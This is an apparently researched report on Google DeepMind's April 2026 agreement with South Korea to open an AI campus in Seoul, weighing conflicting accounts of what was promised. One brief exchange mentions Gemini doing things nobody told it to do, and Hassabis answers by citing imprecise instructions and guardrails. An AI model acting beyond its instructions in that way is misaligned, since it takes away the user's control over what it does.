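# The Google AI Campus in Seoul: the April 2026 plan and what became of it

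## Google, DeepMind and South Korea's AI policy before April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Kim Yong-beom, chief of staff for policy to South Korea's president, announced that Google would open an AI campus in Korea within the year. The same day, the Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, as Yi (2026) reported in *Google to open AI campus in Korea*. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), the campus will be a facility inside Google's Seoul offices where Korean academics and research institutes can work with the company's AI experts. Both sides linked the plan to a board game match in Seoul ten years earlier.

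### The 2016 match

Go, which Koreans call baduk, is a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. It has far too many possible positions for a computer to search through, and for decades programs played it badly. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 (Fortune, 2025), built a program called AlphaGo to play it. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo played five games at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

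Pedestrians followed the games on the streets of Seoul, and Google wrote afterwards that the attention had gone beyond anything it had imagined. The result went down badly. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quoted a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who recalled a gloomy night on which many people drank. The paper also cited analysts who thought Korean companies were far behind and would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States. The government reacted quickly: the science ministry's predecessor set out a development strategy for the AI industry in response to the public attention, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*

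Yeon (2026) recalled in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* that even the name "AI" was unfamiliar in Korea in 2016. So the first AI that many Koreans paid attention to was the one that beat Lee Sedol, a national champion, in Seoul. Lee later retired, and in August 2026 he said that he too had lost a job to AI, but that there was no need to panic.

Officials still treat the AlphaGo match as the start of the AI era. At the April signing, held in the hotel where Lee Sedol had played, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said AlphaGo had "opened the era of AI a decade ago". The date is a flexible convention, though. In November 2025, President Lee Jae Myung called his budget proposal the country's first budget to open the era of AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *10 Trillion Won for the AI Transformation*.

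### The aim of becoming a top-three AI power

Lee Jae Myung, president since June 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared the same goal on 26 September 2024 at the first meeting of a presidential AI committee, held at the Four Seasons Hotel, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee, Who Pledged to Make Korea an AI Powerhouse* reports that Lee campaigned on this goal and pledged 100 trillion won of investment.

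In September 2025 Lee launched a National AI Strategy Committee and told it that the goal was "a core survival strategy". Financial News' *President Lee* (2025) reported that he named four principles: AI that everyone can use, private companies in the lead with state support, laws rebuilt to suit AI, and growth that reaches every region. He also warned that Korea would become technologically dependent if it hesitated. That warning is somewhat at odds with a plan to bring an American company's models into Korean laboratories, and the government's papers do not fully specify how much of the work Korea should do with its own systems.

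In November, Lee asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, more than three times the previous year's amount. He named the United States and China as the other two members of the top three, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*, so in practice Korea is competing for third place. In its national action plan of February 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the strategy committee described the American and Chinese lead in technology as overwhelming and concluded that a policy of catching up had reached its limits. It proposed instead to build on Korean strengths in manufacturing and semiconductors, and set 2030 as the date for reaching the top three in AI technology. The committee's vice chair restated the goal in September 2026, on the body's first anniversary, according to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable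 Global AI Power* (2026).

### Who does what in the Korean government

The science ministry handles most of the work on AI policy. Five of the government's 123 national tasks directly concern AI. According to Kim Don-jeong (2026), in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, the science ministry is responsible for four of them and the interior ministry for the fifth. The February action plan makes 326 recommendations to government bodies, of which 121 go to the science ministry and 32 to the education ministry, the second-highest number. Bae, the science minister, is also a deputy prime minister.

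The presidential office, Cheong Wa Dae (or the Blue House), coordinates between ministries. Kim Yong-beom became its policy chief in June 2025. He had joined the civil service in 1986 and risen to first vice minister of economy and finance. The Asia Business Daily's *Outline of Presidential Office Economic Team Emerges Three Days After Inauguration* predicted that he would act as the "control tower" for the new government's policies. He was responsible for economic, industrial and fiscal affairs, and played a large part in the talks with Washington over tariffs and investment. A deal with a big American company therefore suited his experience, though he was not a specialist in AI or science. He could announce what the president and a visiting chief executive had discussed, but the science ministry had to sign the agreement and carry it out. This is one reason to distinguish Kim's account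 of the campus from the ministry's.

Kim resigned at the end of August 2026, before the plan was complete, amid anger over high-risk investment funds and a housing tax proposal, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026). On 1 October Lee gave the post to Ha Joon-kyung, until then the presidential secretary for economic growth, according to Yi's *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief* (2026).

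Cheong Wa Dae also has a senior secretary for AI, a post that Lee created in 2025. Its first holder, Ha Jung-woo, and the vice chair of the strategy committee both left in April and May 2026 to stand in by-elections, and Lee filled neither post until 30 August. Jang (2026), in *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다*, reported that the science ministry had to take on much of the coordination in the meantime. The two posts below the president with the clearest responsibility for AI strategy were thus vacant in the months right after the Google announcement, when someone would have had to turn it into detailed arrangements.

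### K-Moonshot

The ministry most wanted Google DeepMind's help with K-Moonshot, a plan to speed up research with AI and solve a set of national problems. The action plan required the ministry to draw up a strategy for K-Moonshot by the end of March 2026. The ministry's draft, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), is dated 25 February.

The ministry started from the premise that AI can now take part in every stage of research, from forming hypotheses to designing experiments and analysing data. It argued that Korea has strong researchers in biology and semiconductors, but that their data are scattered and incomplete, and that the country's institutes and companies work separately. As a comparison, it cited the Genesis Mission of November 2025, a White House programme that aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years by pooling federal data and supercomputers.

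One of K-Moonshot's two targets is to double research productivity by 2030. The ministry measures this by Korea's share of the world's top 1% most-cited papers, which it wants to raise from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%, roughly fifth place in the world. This is an odd measure of productivity because it leaves out how much money or labour the papers took. Korea can also double its share only if other countries' shares shrink. Researchers in those countries are adopting AI too, so Korean laboratories could become much faster without raising the figure much.

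The second target is to complete twelve national missions by 2035. They fall into eight fields:

- biotechnology (faster drug development, brain implants)
- energy (ships with small nuclear reactors, fusion, solar cells)
- physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines (humanoid robots, general-purpose robot models)
- space (data centres in orbit)
- materials (independence from imported rare earths)
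- AI scientists
- semiconductors (chips for AI)
- quantum computing

Under the drug mission, the ministry wants drug development to go at least ten times faster, with AI techniques for proposing and optimising new drugs ready by 2030 and ten "blockbuster" drugs by 2035. In each cycle of the process, an AI model designs a candidate molecule, robots run the biological experiments, and the results are used in the next design. The ministry also wants AI predictions of toxicity good enough to replace animal tests. Ten blockbusters in nine years is an ambitious target because clinical trials on people take years, however quickly a computer finds the molecule.

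The AI scientist mission is more open-ended. Its goal is for researchers and AI systems to design hypotheses and run and check experiments together by 2030, and for an AI system to make discoveries on its own by 2035. The ministry planned to bring in private companies' technology for this while developing Korean systems over the longer term. Of the twelve missions, this is closest to the work Google DeepMind already promotes itself for. The February draft mentions Google mainly as a competitor, listing AlphaFold, the company's protein-prediction system, among the signs that large technology firms were moving into the field.

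Each mission has one program director, who has authority over the work from choosing projects to commercial use. The director checks progress against milestones and can reset a project's goals, while a supporting institution handles administration. A task force under Bae oversees the directors. A new National AI for Science Center (NAIS) is to provide shared resources. It would combine research data from 23 institutes with more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models), scientific models and automated laboratories.

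The missions were still candidates in February. Ministers confirmed them in March, and the ministry appointed the twelve directors on 27 May, a month after the Google announcement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony*. The directors' portfolios match the February list. The chief executive of the start-up Asthermorph took the AI scientist mission, and a Hanyang University professor took drug development.

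It is unclear whether the directors have the powers described on paper. The February draft envisaged a special law to support them and proposed drawing much of the money from the existing budgets of institutes and ministries. In June the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state think tank, was still recommending a special law to guarantee the directors' autonomy and give their missions priority in the budget, as Koo (2026) reported in *STEPI outlines execution strategy for K-Moonshot project's success*. At the time of the April agreement, Google DeepMind was joining a programme that had clear targets but no appointed directors and unsettled funding.

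### National Partnerships for AI

The Korean agreement is one of a series of Google DeepMind partnerships with governments. On 18 February 2026, a week before the K-Moonshot draft, the company introduced its National Partnerships for AI initiative, which offers governments access to its models and expertise for science, education, public services and security. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) presented the initiative together with a new Indian partnership and described it as building on work with the American and British governments. Google DeepMind's *National Partnerships for AI* also lists Singapore.

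Britain is the most useful comparison because its government published the full text of its agreement on 11 December 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), promises British scientists priority access to four of the company's scientific systems, all of which later appeared in the Korean announcement. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, gets priority technical access to the company's most capable ones.

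Other parts of the British text are much less firm and stop short of promising results. Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model for England's school curriculum, it "may offer" engineers to government departments, and the two sides "will explore" a Gemini package for civil servants. The text does not include a campus or a number of researchers.

### What a memorandum of understanding binds

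An MOU is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Governments and companies use one to announce a direction before they have worked out the details. It usually creates no duty that a court would enforce, but this depends on its wording and what the parties meant by it, not on its title alone. Careful drafters therefore state whether the MOU is binding. Some MOUs contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality.

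The British agreement with Google DeepMind is explicitly "voluntary, not legally binding". It runs for 36 months, creates no financial commitments, and gives Google DeepMind no advantage in bidding for government contracts. The parties must follow privacy law when they share data, as the law already requires, and they need a separate agreement before they exchange any personal data.

The Korean government was already using MOUs at home. Under the K-Moonshot draft, companies that want to take part declare an interest, submit a letter of intent and then sign an MOU with the science ministry before the joint work starts. An MOU of this kind establishes whom officials should contact and what they will negotiate. A lease, a budget or a posting of staff abroad normally needs a separate contract.

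## The meeting of 27 April 2026 and what each side said was agreed

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and at the time its chief executive, came to Seoul in late April 2026 for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match. He met President Lee at Cheong Wa Dae on the afternoon of Monday 27 April. Kim Yong-beom then briefed reporters on the conversation, and Hassabis went on to the Four Seasons Hotel to sign the memorandum with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. The Asia Business Daily reported that Kim spoke of the memorandum as something the two sides still planned to sign. His account of the campus and its researchers was therefore based on the conversation, and it may or may not match the memorandum signed later that day.

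### The conversation with President Lee

The meeting began at 3 p.m., according to Lee Sung Jun's article in Diplomacy Journal, *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, which seems to follow the presidential office's briefing closely. Hassabis brought Wilson White, Google's head of global public policy, and the chief executive of Google Korea. The Korean side included Bae, Kim, the president's spokesperson Jeon Eun-soo and Ha Jung-woo, the senior secretary for AI. Financial News reported on 28 April that President Lee had approved the resignations of Ha and Jeon that day.

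Reporters heard the opening exchange. Lee told Hassabis that AlphaGo's victory had shocked the whole nation. He said he often used Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked whether it was a bug when the model did things nobody had told it to do. Hassabis replied that imprecise instructions can send a model in a slightly different direction, and that AI needs guardrails. He gave Lee a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had signed.

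Kim is the main public source for the rest of the conversation. He said Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task a human can, within five years and possibly by 2030. Hassabis made much the same forecast in public at the signing, which supports Kim's account on that point.

Lee and Hassabis also discussed basic income "at length", Kim said, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*. A basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. Lee said he had been talking about it for more than 20 years and asked whether the AI era was when people would need it. The Reuters report *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, 2026) says instead that Lee raised the need for a "base wage" in case AI causes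 job losses. That sounds like a narrower policy that would pay only people who lose their jobs, but it is probably a loose translation, because the other accounts have Lee asking about basic income and separately stressing the need to prepare for unemployment. In both versions, Lee raised the idea without announcing a scheme, an amount or a date.

According to Kim, Hassabis said that the effect on jobs was hard to predict but that the economy would need a new model, with a different definition of work and some redistribution of wealth. He agreed that basic income was necessary. He added that the state could provide housing, education, transport and health care while making some use of capital markets, and that the productivity gained from robots could help to support workers. (In Lee Sung Jun's version, the support would go to the workers who train the robots.)

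Two weeks later, on 11 May, Kim himself took up the idea, proposing on Facebook a "national dividend" that would return part of the gains from AI infrastructure to all citizens. The presidential office said the next day that this was his personal opinion and was unrelated to any internal review, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. So the talk with Hassabis had not become government policy by mid-May, at least officially.

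### Kim's briefing

Kim said that Hassabis had disclosed the campus plan during the meeting. He described the campus as a place where Korea's top scientists could use Google's latest models in joint research with Google's scientists, with some opportunities for interns. He expected the wider partnership on K-Moonshot to produce large advances in biotechnology, weather and climate science, and energy.

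He also reported that Lee had asked Google DeepMind to become a core partner in a "Global AI Hub", a Korean plan to work with governments, companies and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Hassabis praised the idea and said Google would look for opportunities to take part. This hub is separate from the AI Campus, although Google and the science ministry also describe the campus as a hub.

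Press reports differ on Kim's claim that the campus would be a first. Kim and Jin, like Lee Sung Jun, reported that it would be the first of its kind in the world, while The Asia Business Daily reported that it would be the first outside the United Kingdom. These versions conflict unless the British facility is a different kind of place. Google DeepMind did not describe the campus as a first in its own announcement. The narrower claim, that it would be the first outside the United Kingdom, is safer to repeat.

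Kim had a clear interest in making the results sound firm, which is a reason to look for confirmation from Google, though it doesn't make his account false. He grouped the visit with Lee's earlier meetings with the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and SoftBank, and argued that such people come to Korea for its chips, factories, infrastructure and talent. He called this evidence that the country was becoming an irreplaceable partner. He also denied any bargain over Google Maps, which he called "completely unrelated" to the meeting.

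### The memorandum

The MOU covers joint research in AI and science, the development of AI talent, and the responsible use of AI. The science ministry gave the fullest account of its contents, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*.

The two sides plan joint research on life sciences, weather and climate, and AI scientists. They also want to develop and test AI models and tools, use scientific data and support Korea's research hubs for AI in biology. Joint projects and researcher exchanges are to centre on the National AI for Science Center, which was due to open the following month. The two sides will also look for internships at Google DeepMind, and study safety frameworks and safeguards with the Korean AI Safety Institute.

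According to Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis summarised the three areas a little differently at the ceremony, as scientific progress through the sharing of models, the training of the next generation, and AI safety. Sharing models is a smaller undertaking than the ministry's "joint research", because a company can do it by giving a laboratory access, while joint research also takes up the company's scientists' time.

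The most concrete part of the agreement is its arrangement for follow-up. A joint working group will settle the details, meeting by video every quarter and in person once a year. Straight after the signing, the two sides held a roundtable on faster scientific discovery and possible joint projects. Participants included two professors who work on biology and drug development, from Seoul National University and the technical university KAIST, the director of the new national centre, and the chief technology officer of AIM Intelligence, who specialises in AI safety.

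Neither side appears to have published the text of the MOU, a sum of money or any binding duty, although similar documents are public. Britain published its agreement with Google DeepMind in full. Eight weeks before the Seoul signing, the same Korean ministry signed a science agreement with Singapore, and Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry offered the complete document for download in *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Without the Korean text, outsiders cannot check whether it rules out legal force, as the British agreement does. The ministry's description suggests a loose agreement. Yonhap's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to "explore practical ways to cooperate" and to "identify" internships. DigitalToday's *Government joins hands with Google DeepMind to step up K-Moonshot* reported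 that the two sides would provide internships, which is more than the ministry had promised.

It is also unclear whether the MOU covers the campus. Kim and Jin described the document as a memorandum "on the campus". The ministry's account lists the campus under talent, as something Google will set up to support the cooperation. Google DeepMind signed the MOU, but the campus belongs to Google, its parent company. Google DeepMind did state in its written announcement that Google "will establish" the campus, but it gave no opening date. The end-of-2026 deadline comes from Kim and, a day later, the science ministry.

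### The request for at least ten researchers

Kim's most specific claim was that Google would send people to Korea. Yi quoted him as saying that Hassabis "agreed to actively consider dispatching Google researchers to Korea". He immediately added, "The CEO instantly accepted our request to send at least 10." These statements are hard to reconcile, because agreeing to consider a request is not the same as accepting it. Another report of Kim's remarks, by Kim and Jin, said only that Hassabis would consider sending researchers.

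Kim very probably made both of the contradictory statements, since the Asia Business Daily and Lee Sung Jun also reported both. MLex's *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026) includes an official Korean text of the briefing for subscribers to that news service. The English versions are a poor basis for arguing over single words, because the Asia Business Daily labels its report of the signing as an AI-assisted translation, and Lee Sung Jun's wording makes it look as if Hassabis had asked for the ten people himself.

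The reports also disagree about who would come and from where.

| Account | Who would come | From where | Hassabis's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, 27 April | At least 10 Google researchers | Unspecified | Would "actively consider" it, and "instantly accepted" |
| The Asia Business Daily, 27 April | At least 10 researchers | Unspecified | Google was considering it, and agreed immediately |
| Kim and Jin, 27 April | At least 10 engineers | Google's US headquarters | Would consider it |
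| The Asia Business Daily, 28 April | 10 Google DeepMind employees | Unspecified | "Responded positively" |
| Google DeepMind, 27 April | "AI experts", with no number | Unspecified | No mention of a request |

The fourth account, The Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*, attributed the request to President Lee personally. Above the article, the newspaper wrote only that the company was "considering" the move.

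These differences would affect who came to Seoul and what they did there. Google DeepMind is based in London and Google's headquarters are in California, so engineers from the American headquarters might not belong to Google DeepMind. Engineers might help Korean laboratories run Google's software, while research scientists could lead their own projects. None of the five accounts gives an arrival date or a length of stay, so ten people could meet the request as reported by visiting for a week or by moving to Seoul for three years. The Asia Business Daily's second report comes closest to describing a long posting, since it says Lee asked for employees to be "stationed" at the campus.

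Hassabis probably said he would gladly consider sending people, then agreed without haggling when the Korean side named ten as a minimum. If so, Reuters had the substance right and Kim exaggerated only a little. Hassabis may instead have begun cautiously and then firmly agreed when pressed for a number, which fits Kim's "instantly" better. Even if he meant it, Google still has to choose the people, pay for them and persuade them to go before anyone is posted.

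Hassabis's public remarks support the cautious reading. Asked about the campus at the signing, he said that he had "hoped there would be active exchanges of people" and that the two sides had discussed how to build a working-level team, according to Financial News. He did not mention the figure of ten. The ministry also referred to exchanges of researchers, but these were to focus on the national science centre and could involve Koreans going abroad as much as Google staff coming to Seoul.

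Abroad, The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026) opened by stating without qualification that Hassabis had accepted a request for at least ten engineers from the US headquarters. This combined the American origin reported by Reuters with the stronger answer reported by The Korea Times; neither had published both. Further down, the article also reported that Hassabis had confirmed he would "actively consider" sending researchers.

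The figure of ten and the immediate acceptance therefore rest on Kim's account. The Asia Business Daily also reported the exchange on 28 April, but it gave no source and may have been repeating him. The detail about the American headquarters also comes from Kim, and only Reuters reported it. None of the others in the room, including Bae and White, appears to have confirmed the number publicly. This makes the ten researchers the least well supported of the main promises, well behind the campus, which Google DeepMind had put in writing.

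### Meetings with Korean companies

Hassabis spent much of the next two days with business leaders. On 28 April he met the chairmen of South Korea's four largest conglomerates: Jay Y. Lee of Samsung Electronics, Chey Tae-won of SK, Chung Euisun of Hyundai Motor and Koo Kwang-mo of LG. Asia Today's *Google DeepMind CEO meets South Korean business leaders* (2026) reported that industry observers thought the talks with Samsung and SK probably concerned memory chips, and that those with Hyundai and LG may have covered cars, home appliances and robots. Hassabis had said beforehand only that he wanted deeper partnerships and "new joint projects", and Asia Today reported no agreement from any of the four meetings.

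The guesses are plausible, because Google already did business with most of these groups. The AI processors it designs, called TPUs, need high-bandwidth memory, a type of fast stacked chip that Samsung and SK hynix make. Samsung has put Gemini on its Galaxy phones since 2024. Financial News also pointed to a plan for 50,000 Hyundai electric cars to join the fleet of Waymo, Google's robotaxi affiliate. Google therefore had commercial reasons, apart from K-Moonshot, to want good relations in Seoul.

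On 29 April Google DeepMind held a closed "Leaders AI Roundtable" with 17 companies, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026). The companies ranged well beyond heavy industry and included the internet company Kakao, the travel platform Yanolja, the entertainment group CJ ENM and the retailer GS Retail. According to DigitalToday's *Google DeepMind says AGI frontier will open a new renaissance*, Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of the AI company ScatterLab, later described asking at the roundtable why models show "jagged intelligence" and when this would end. The term means that models do well at some hard tasks but fail at easier ones.

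The public part of the day was "Google for Korea 2026", which Hassabis called the highlight of his trip. He spoke about the decade since AlphaGo and told the audience that young people who learned to use AI tools would in effect have "superpowers". He also played a commemorative game of Go against the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo. Financial News reported that evening that Google DeepMind's researchers would take part directly in large national research projects through the campus. Two days earlier, Hassabis had said only that he hoped for exchanges of people.

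## The planned site, its size and who would use it

Google DeepMind described the campus as an "AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices" and gave no address or floor area. A day later, the science ministry said Google would completely remodel its existing startup campus in Gangnam, a business district in southern Seoul, on a site of about 2,000 square metres, according to The Asia Business Daily.

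### One site or two

These descriptions very probably refer to the same place. AP's *Google opens its first Asia startup campus in Seoul* (2015) gives the campus's size as 2,000 square metres, the same figure as the ministry's. Google for Startups' *Welcome to Campus Seoul* puts it on level B2 of Autoway Tower, 417 Yeongdong-daero, in Gangnam. Google runs the space, so "within its Seoul offices" is a loose but fair description.

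Google had also just emptied the site. Google for Startups, the company's support programme for young firms, told members that it was "temporarily pausing operations" there from 13 March 2026. The pause began a little over six weeks before Hassabis told President Lee about the AI Campus.

Some doubt remains about the site because Google's April announcement did not name the building. Quartz wrote that Google would house the campus in its "existing Seoul offices", which could also mean the floors where Google Korea's own staff work. If so, the ministry was wrong about the site, which seems unlikely given how much detail it gave. The ministry's figure of 2,000 square metres may simply be the size of the old premises, in which case the new campus would occupy at most that much space.

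Even the whole space would hold only about 200 people at ten square metres each, a common allowance for offices, and fewer if Google keeps an events hall. The ten or more researchers Kim spoke of would need only a small part of it. Going by its address, the site is below ground, which suits computer work better than laboratory work. Neither Google nor the ministry appears to have announced a biology laboratory or a data centre there. The ministry planned to provide processors and automated laboratories through its own National AI for Science Center, so scientists could run their experiments in one place and meet Google's staff in another.

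### The startup campus since 2015

Google opened Campus Seoul in May 2015, after opening similar sites in London and Tel Aviv. More than 1,000 people had signed up during a trial period of a few weeks, according to Google's *Come start something with us at Campus Seoul*. The early programmes included Campus for Moms, a nine-week startup school that new parents could attend with their babies.

Members of the campus could use the café and garden, meet other founders and go to events. A small number of growing companies got dedicated desks, meeting rooms and mentoring. Buaeri reported in *Google Startup Campus Opens Recruitment for New Tenants* that Google had selected four to six resident companies before it changed how it recruited them. Most of the people who used the building were therefore visitors.

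The campus closed in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Google moved its programmes online. The campus reopened on 29 June 2022. By then it had supported more than 100 startups, according to Google Korea (2022), and had begun working through partners in Busan and Incheon to reach companies outside the capital.

By the tenth anniversary in June 2025, the number of startups had passed 200. They had raised about 1.4 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) and created 5,136 jobs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Startup Campus Marks 10th Anniversary, Attracts 1.4 Trillion Won in Investments*. Venture Square's *Google Startup Campus to Hold 'Startup AI Festival'* reported that the campus had about 50,000 members and had hosted about 2,400 programmes and events.

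All of these figures come from Google. They show that many people used the campus, but not how much it helped them, because Google counted everything its startups raised and did not compare them with similar companies that never used the campus. Google presumably also picked promising firms. One of its success stories is Wanted Lab, a recruitment technology company that joined the first group in 2015 with five employees. By 2024 it was listed on the stock market and had 200 employees, according to its chief executive in Deloitte's *Google Korea 20th Anniversary Partnership Report* (2024). He credited Google with much of his company's success in supporting other startups.

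The future of the startup campus is less clear. In its March notice, Google said it was changing strategy to focus on "global programs and resources for startups" and promised news of a "next chapter". The notice did not mention an AI campus. A complete remodelling for a different purpose is hard to reconcile with a temporary pause, unless the AI Campus is itself the next chapter.

Google had already given up similar spaces elsewhere. City AM's *Google Campus closes in the end of an era* reported that Google decided not to reopen its London startup campus after the pandemic, arguing that it could support companies across the country "without a physical space". It then closed the Madrid campus after ten years. This Week in Coworking's *Google Campus closure sparks local infrastructure debate* (2025) describes Madrid as the third such closure, after London and Berlin. Google might therefore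 have closed the Seoul space to startups even if nobody had proposed an AI Campus.

Google continued to support Korean startups without the building. From April 2026 it ran a ten-week accelerator that gave 14 AI companies technical help and business advice. Applications rose by around 50% from the year before, according to *Google for Startups Accelerator Korea showcases 14 AI startups at demo day* (Choo, 2026). The companies presented their work on 15 July at the Shilla, a Seoul hotel. An accelerator can replace the mentoring, but it reaches far fewer people than a café and events hall with 50,000 members.

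The government presented the AI Campus as new, but if the ministry is right about the site, Google has run those premises since 2015 and startups have lost the use of them. Korean founders and startup associations would then have some basis for complaining that the campus takes room from startups or is an old space under a new name, though none appears to have done so publicly. Google could reply that the accelerator continues and that startups will be among the users of the new campus.

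Jeremy Bamberg, chief operating officer of the coworking company Factory, saw the Madrid closure as a chance for the city to build locally owned infrastructure for startups in place of programmes that depend on a large corporation. University researchers who come to rely on the AI Campus in Seoul would also face the risk that Google decides to use the space for something else.

### Universities, institutes and startups

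Kim presented the campus mainly as a benefit to both Korean business and research. In Yi's summary, he expected it to help Google cooperate with "startups and researchers", while Kim and Jin reported that he spoke of local engineers and startups. Google DeepMind promised a hub for "Korean academia and research institutions" and did not mention startups in its description of the campus. It named Seoul National University, KAIST and the science ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs as the first places where it would explore joint work.

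The ministry's list covered academia, researchers and startups, The Asia Business Daily reported from the signing. Two days later, at its own event in Seoul, Google also described the campus as a hub for Korean partners, academia and startups, according to DigitalToday's *Google to be AI partner for Korean industry* (2026). So Google did not mean to exclude startups. The difference is more likely one of emphasis, because Google DeepMind was announcing a science partnership and Kim was an economic official talking to political reporters.

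The emphasis still matters, because the two groups would want different things from a small building. A university team working on proteins already has an office and a laboratory, so it would mostly want access to Google DeepMind's scientific models and time with the people who built them. It could get much of this remotely, which may suit KAIST, as its main campus is in Daejeon, about 140 kilometres from Seoul. A startup is more likely to need desks, engineering advice and introductions to customers. It may also want to keep its plans secret, including from Google, whereas academics usually want to publish.

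A campus for both the named institutions and startups would need rules about who gets in, who chooses the projects and who owns the results. Google and the ministry do not appear to have set out any when they announced the plan. The named institutions were in the strongest position because Google DeepMind had committed in writing to explore working with them, while startups were only mentioned in a list.

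### The claim to be the first

Google already had an AI Campus in London. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, opened it on 27 November 2024 in Somers Town, Camden, near Google's future offices at King's Cross. Weinstein's *Google launches the London AI Campus* described it as "an educational pilot" to support local AI talent. The first group was 32 students aged 16 to 18, who would receive mentoring from Google DeepMind and work on projects applying AI to fields such as health and the arts, according to Cyprus Mail's *British PM opens Google backed AI campus to inspire students* (2024).

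Google DeepMind intends the Seoul campus for professional scientists, while the London campus is essentially a teaching project for teenagers. The London campus offered three places to each secondary school in Camden and gave preference to pupils eligible for free school meals. Lister-Fell (2024) reported in *Google opens AI campus in Somers Town* that the two-year pilot had begun that September.

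This largely explains the conflicting press reports. Kim's claim that the campus would be the first of its kind in the world is defensible if "kind" means a Google site for joint research with a country's scientists, but wrong if it means a place that Google has called an AI Campus. The Next Web made that mistake in its headline, which described the Seoul site as the company's "first AI campus in the world". An early version of Yi's article also included the worldwide claim, but the version updated that evening did not.

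The rival claim, that Seoul would have the first AI campus outside the United Kingdom, is accurate as far as the name goes but a little misleading, because it suggests that Britain already had a facility like the one planned for Seoul. Financial News, DigitalToday and Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) all explained the exception by noting that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. None of them mentioned the Camden students. The reporters may have assumed that the headquarters was the first campus.

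In either version, Seoul would not be Google DeepMind's first research base in Asia, because the company had announced a laboratory in Singapore five months earlier in *We're expanding our presence in Singapore to advance AI* (Ibrahim, 2025). According to the press release, the growing Singapore team would include research scientists and software engineers working on Gemini's core abilities and on how well AI handles the region's languages and cultures. The company's Asia-Pacific staff had more than doubled in the year before.

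Most people in a laboratory of this sort are the company's own employees. Google DeepMind hires them, decides what they work on and uses the results in its products. They may collaborate with local universities, as the Singapore laboratory is supposed to, but they can work without outsiders. A campus for joint work depends on its visitors. Korean scientists would bring the problems and data, and Google would supply models and some expert help, perhaps from staff who live elsewhere. Such a campus is cheaper to set up and easier to close than a laboratory, but it does less to build a permanent group of top AI researchers in the country, which is presumably why the Korean side asked for at least ten people.

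The campus would start to resemble a small laboratory if Google stationed ten researchers in Gangnam for several years, but without them it would be closer to a visitor centre that offers good software. In its Singapore announcement, Google DeepMind described the kinds of scientists and engineers who would work there and what they would do. For Seoul, it mentioned only "AI experts" and did not describe their work.

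### The reasons given for choosing Korea

Most of the stated reasons come from Google. In its written announcement, Google DeepMind said Korea led the world in "AI innovation density" and had the fastest-growing rate of AI adoption among the 30 largest economies. It did not define "innovation density", which may refer to patents per head. Adoption can grow quickly from a low base.

Hassabis told reporters that Korea had a "great industrial base" in the key areas of AI, from chips to robotics, and he singled out Seoul National University and KAIST for their research. Yoon Koo, the head of Google Korea, gave a more commercial reason at the company's event on 29 April, saying that Korea was the fastest-growing market for Gemini in the Asia-Pacific region. He added that 82% of users there saw AI as a partner that helps them grow, according to DigitalToday.

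On the government's side, Kim had also pointed to chips, factories and talent. The Asia Business Daily added its own explanation, the government's drive to become a top-three AI power, but did not attribute this to Google.

Only the universities relate directly to a campus for scientific research. Chips and robots matter a great deal to Google's business with Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and Gemini's popularity is a reason to sell more of it, but none of these does much to explain a site for work on proteins and weather. Google probably also chose Seoul because it already had a suitable space in Gangnam that it had just stopped using, though neither side gave this as a reason. When Google opened that space in 2015, it explained its choice of Seoul in much the same way, citing South Korea's flourishing startups and widespread use of smartphones, AP reported.

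## The scientific AI systems offered to Korean researchers

In its April announcement, Google DeepMind named five AI systems for joint work with Korean researchers. AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext are specialised models that each predict one kind of thing. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist are built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model.

The company said it would "begin by exploring collaborations" and gave the five systems as examples, so every Korean use in this table is a proposal.

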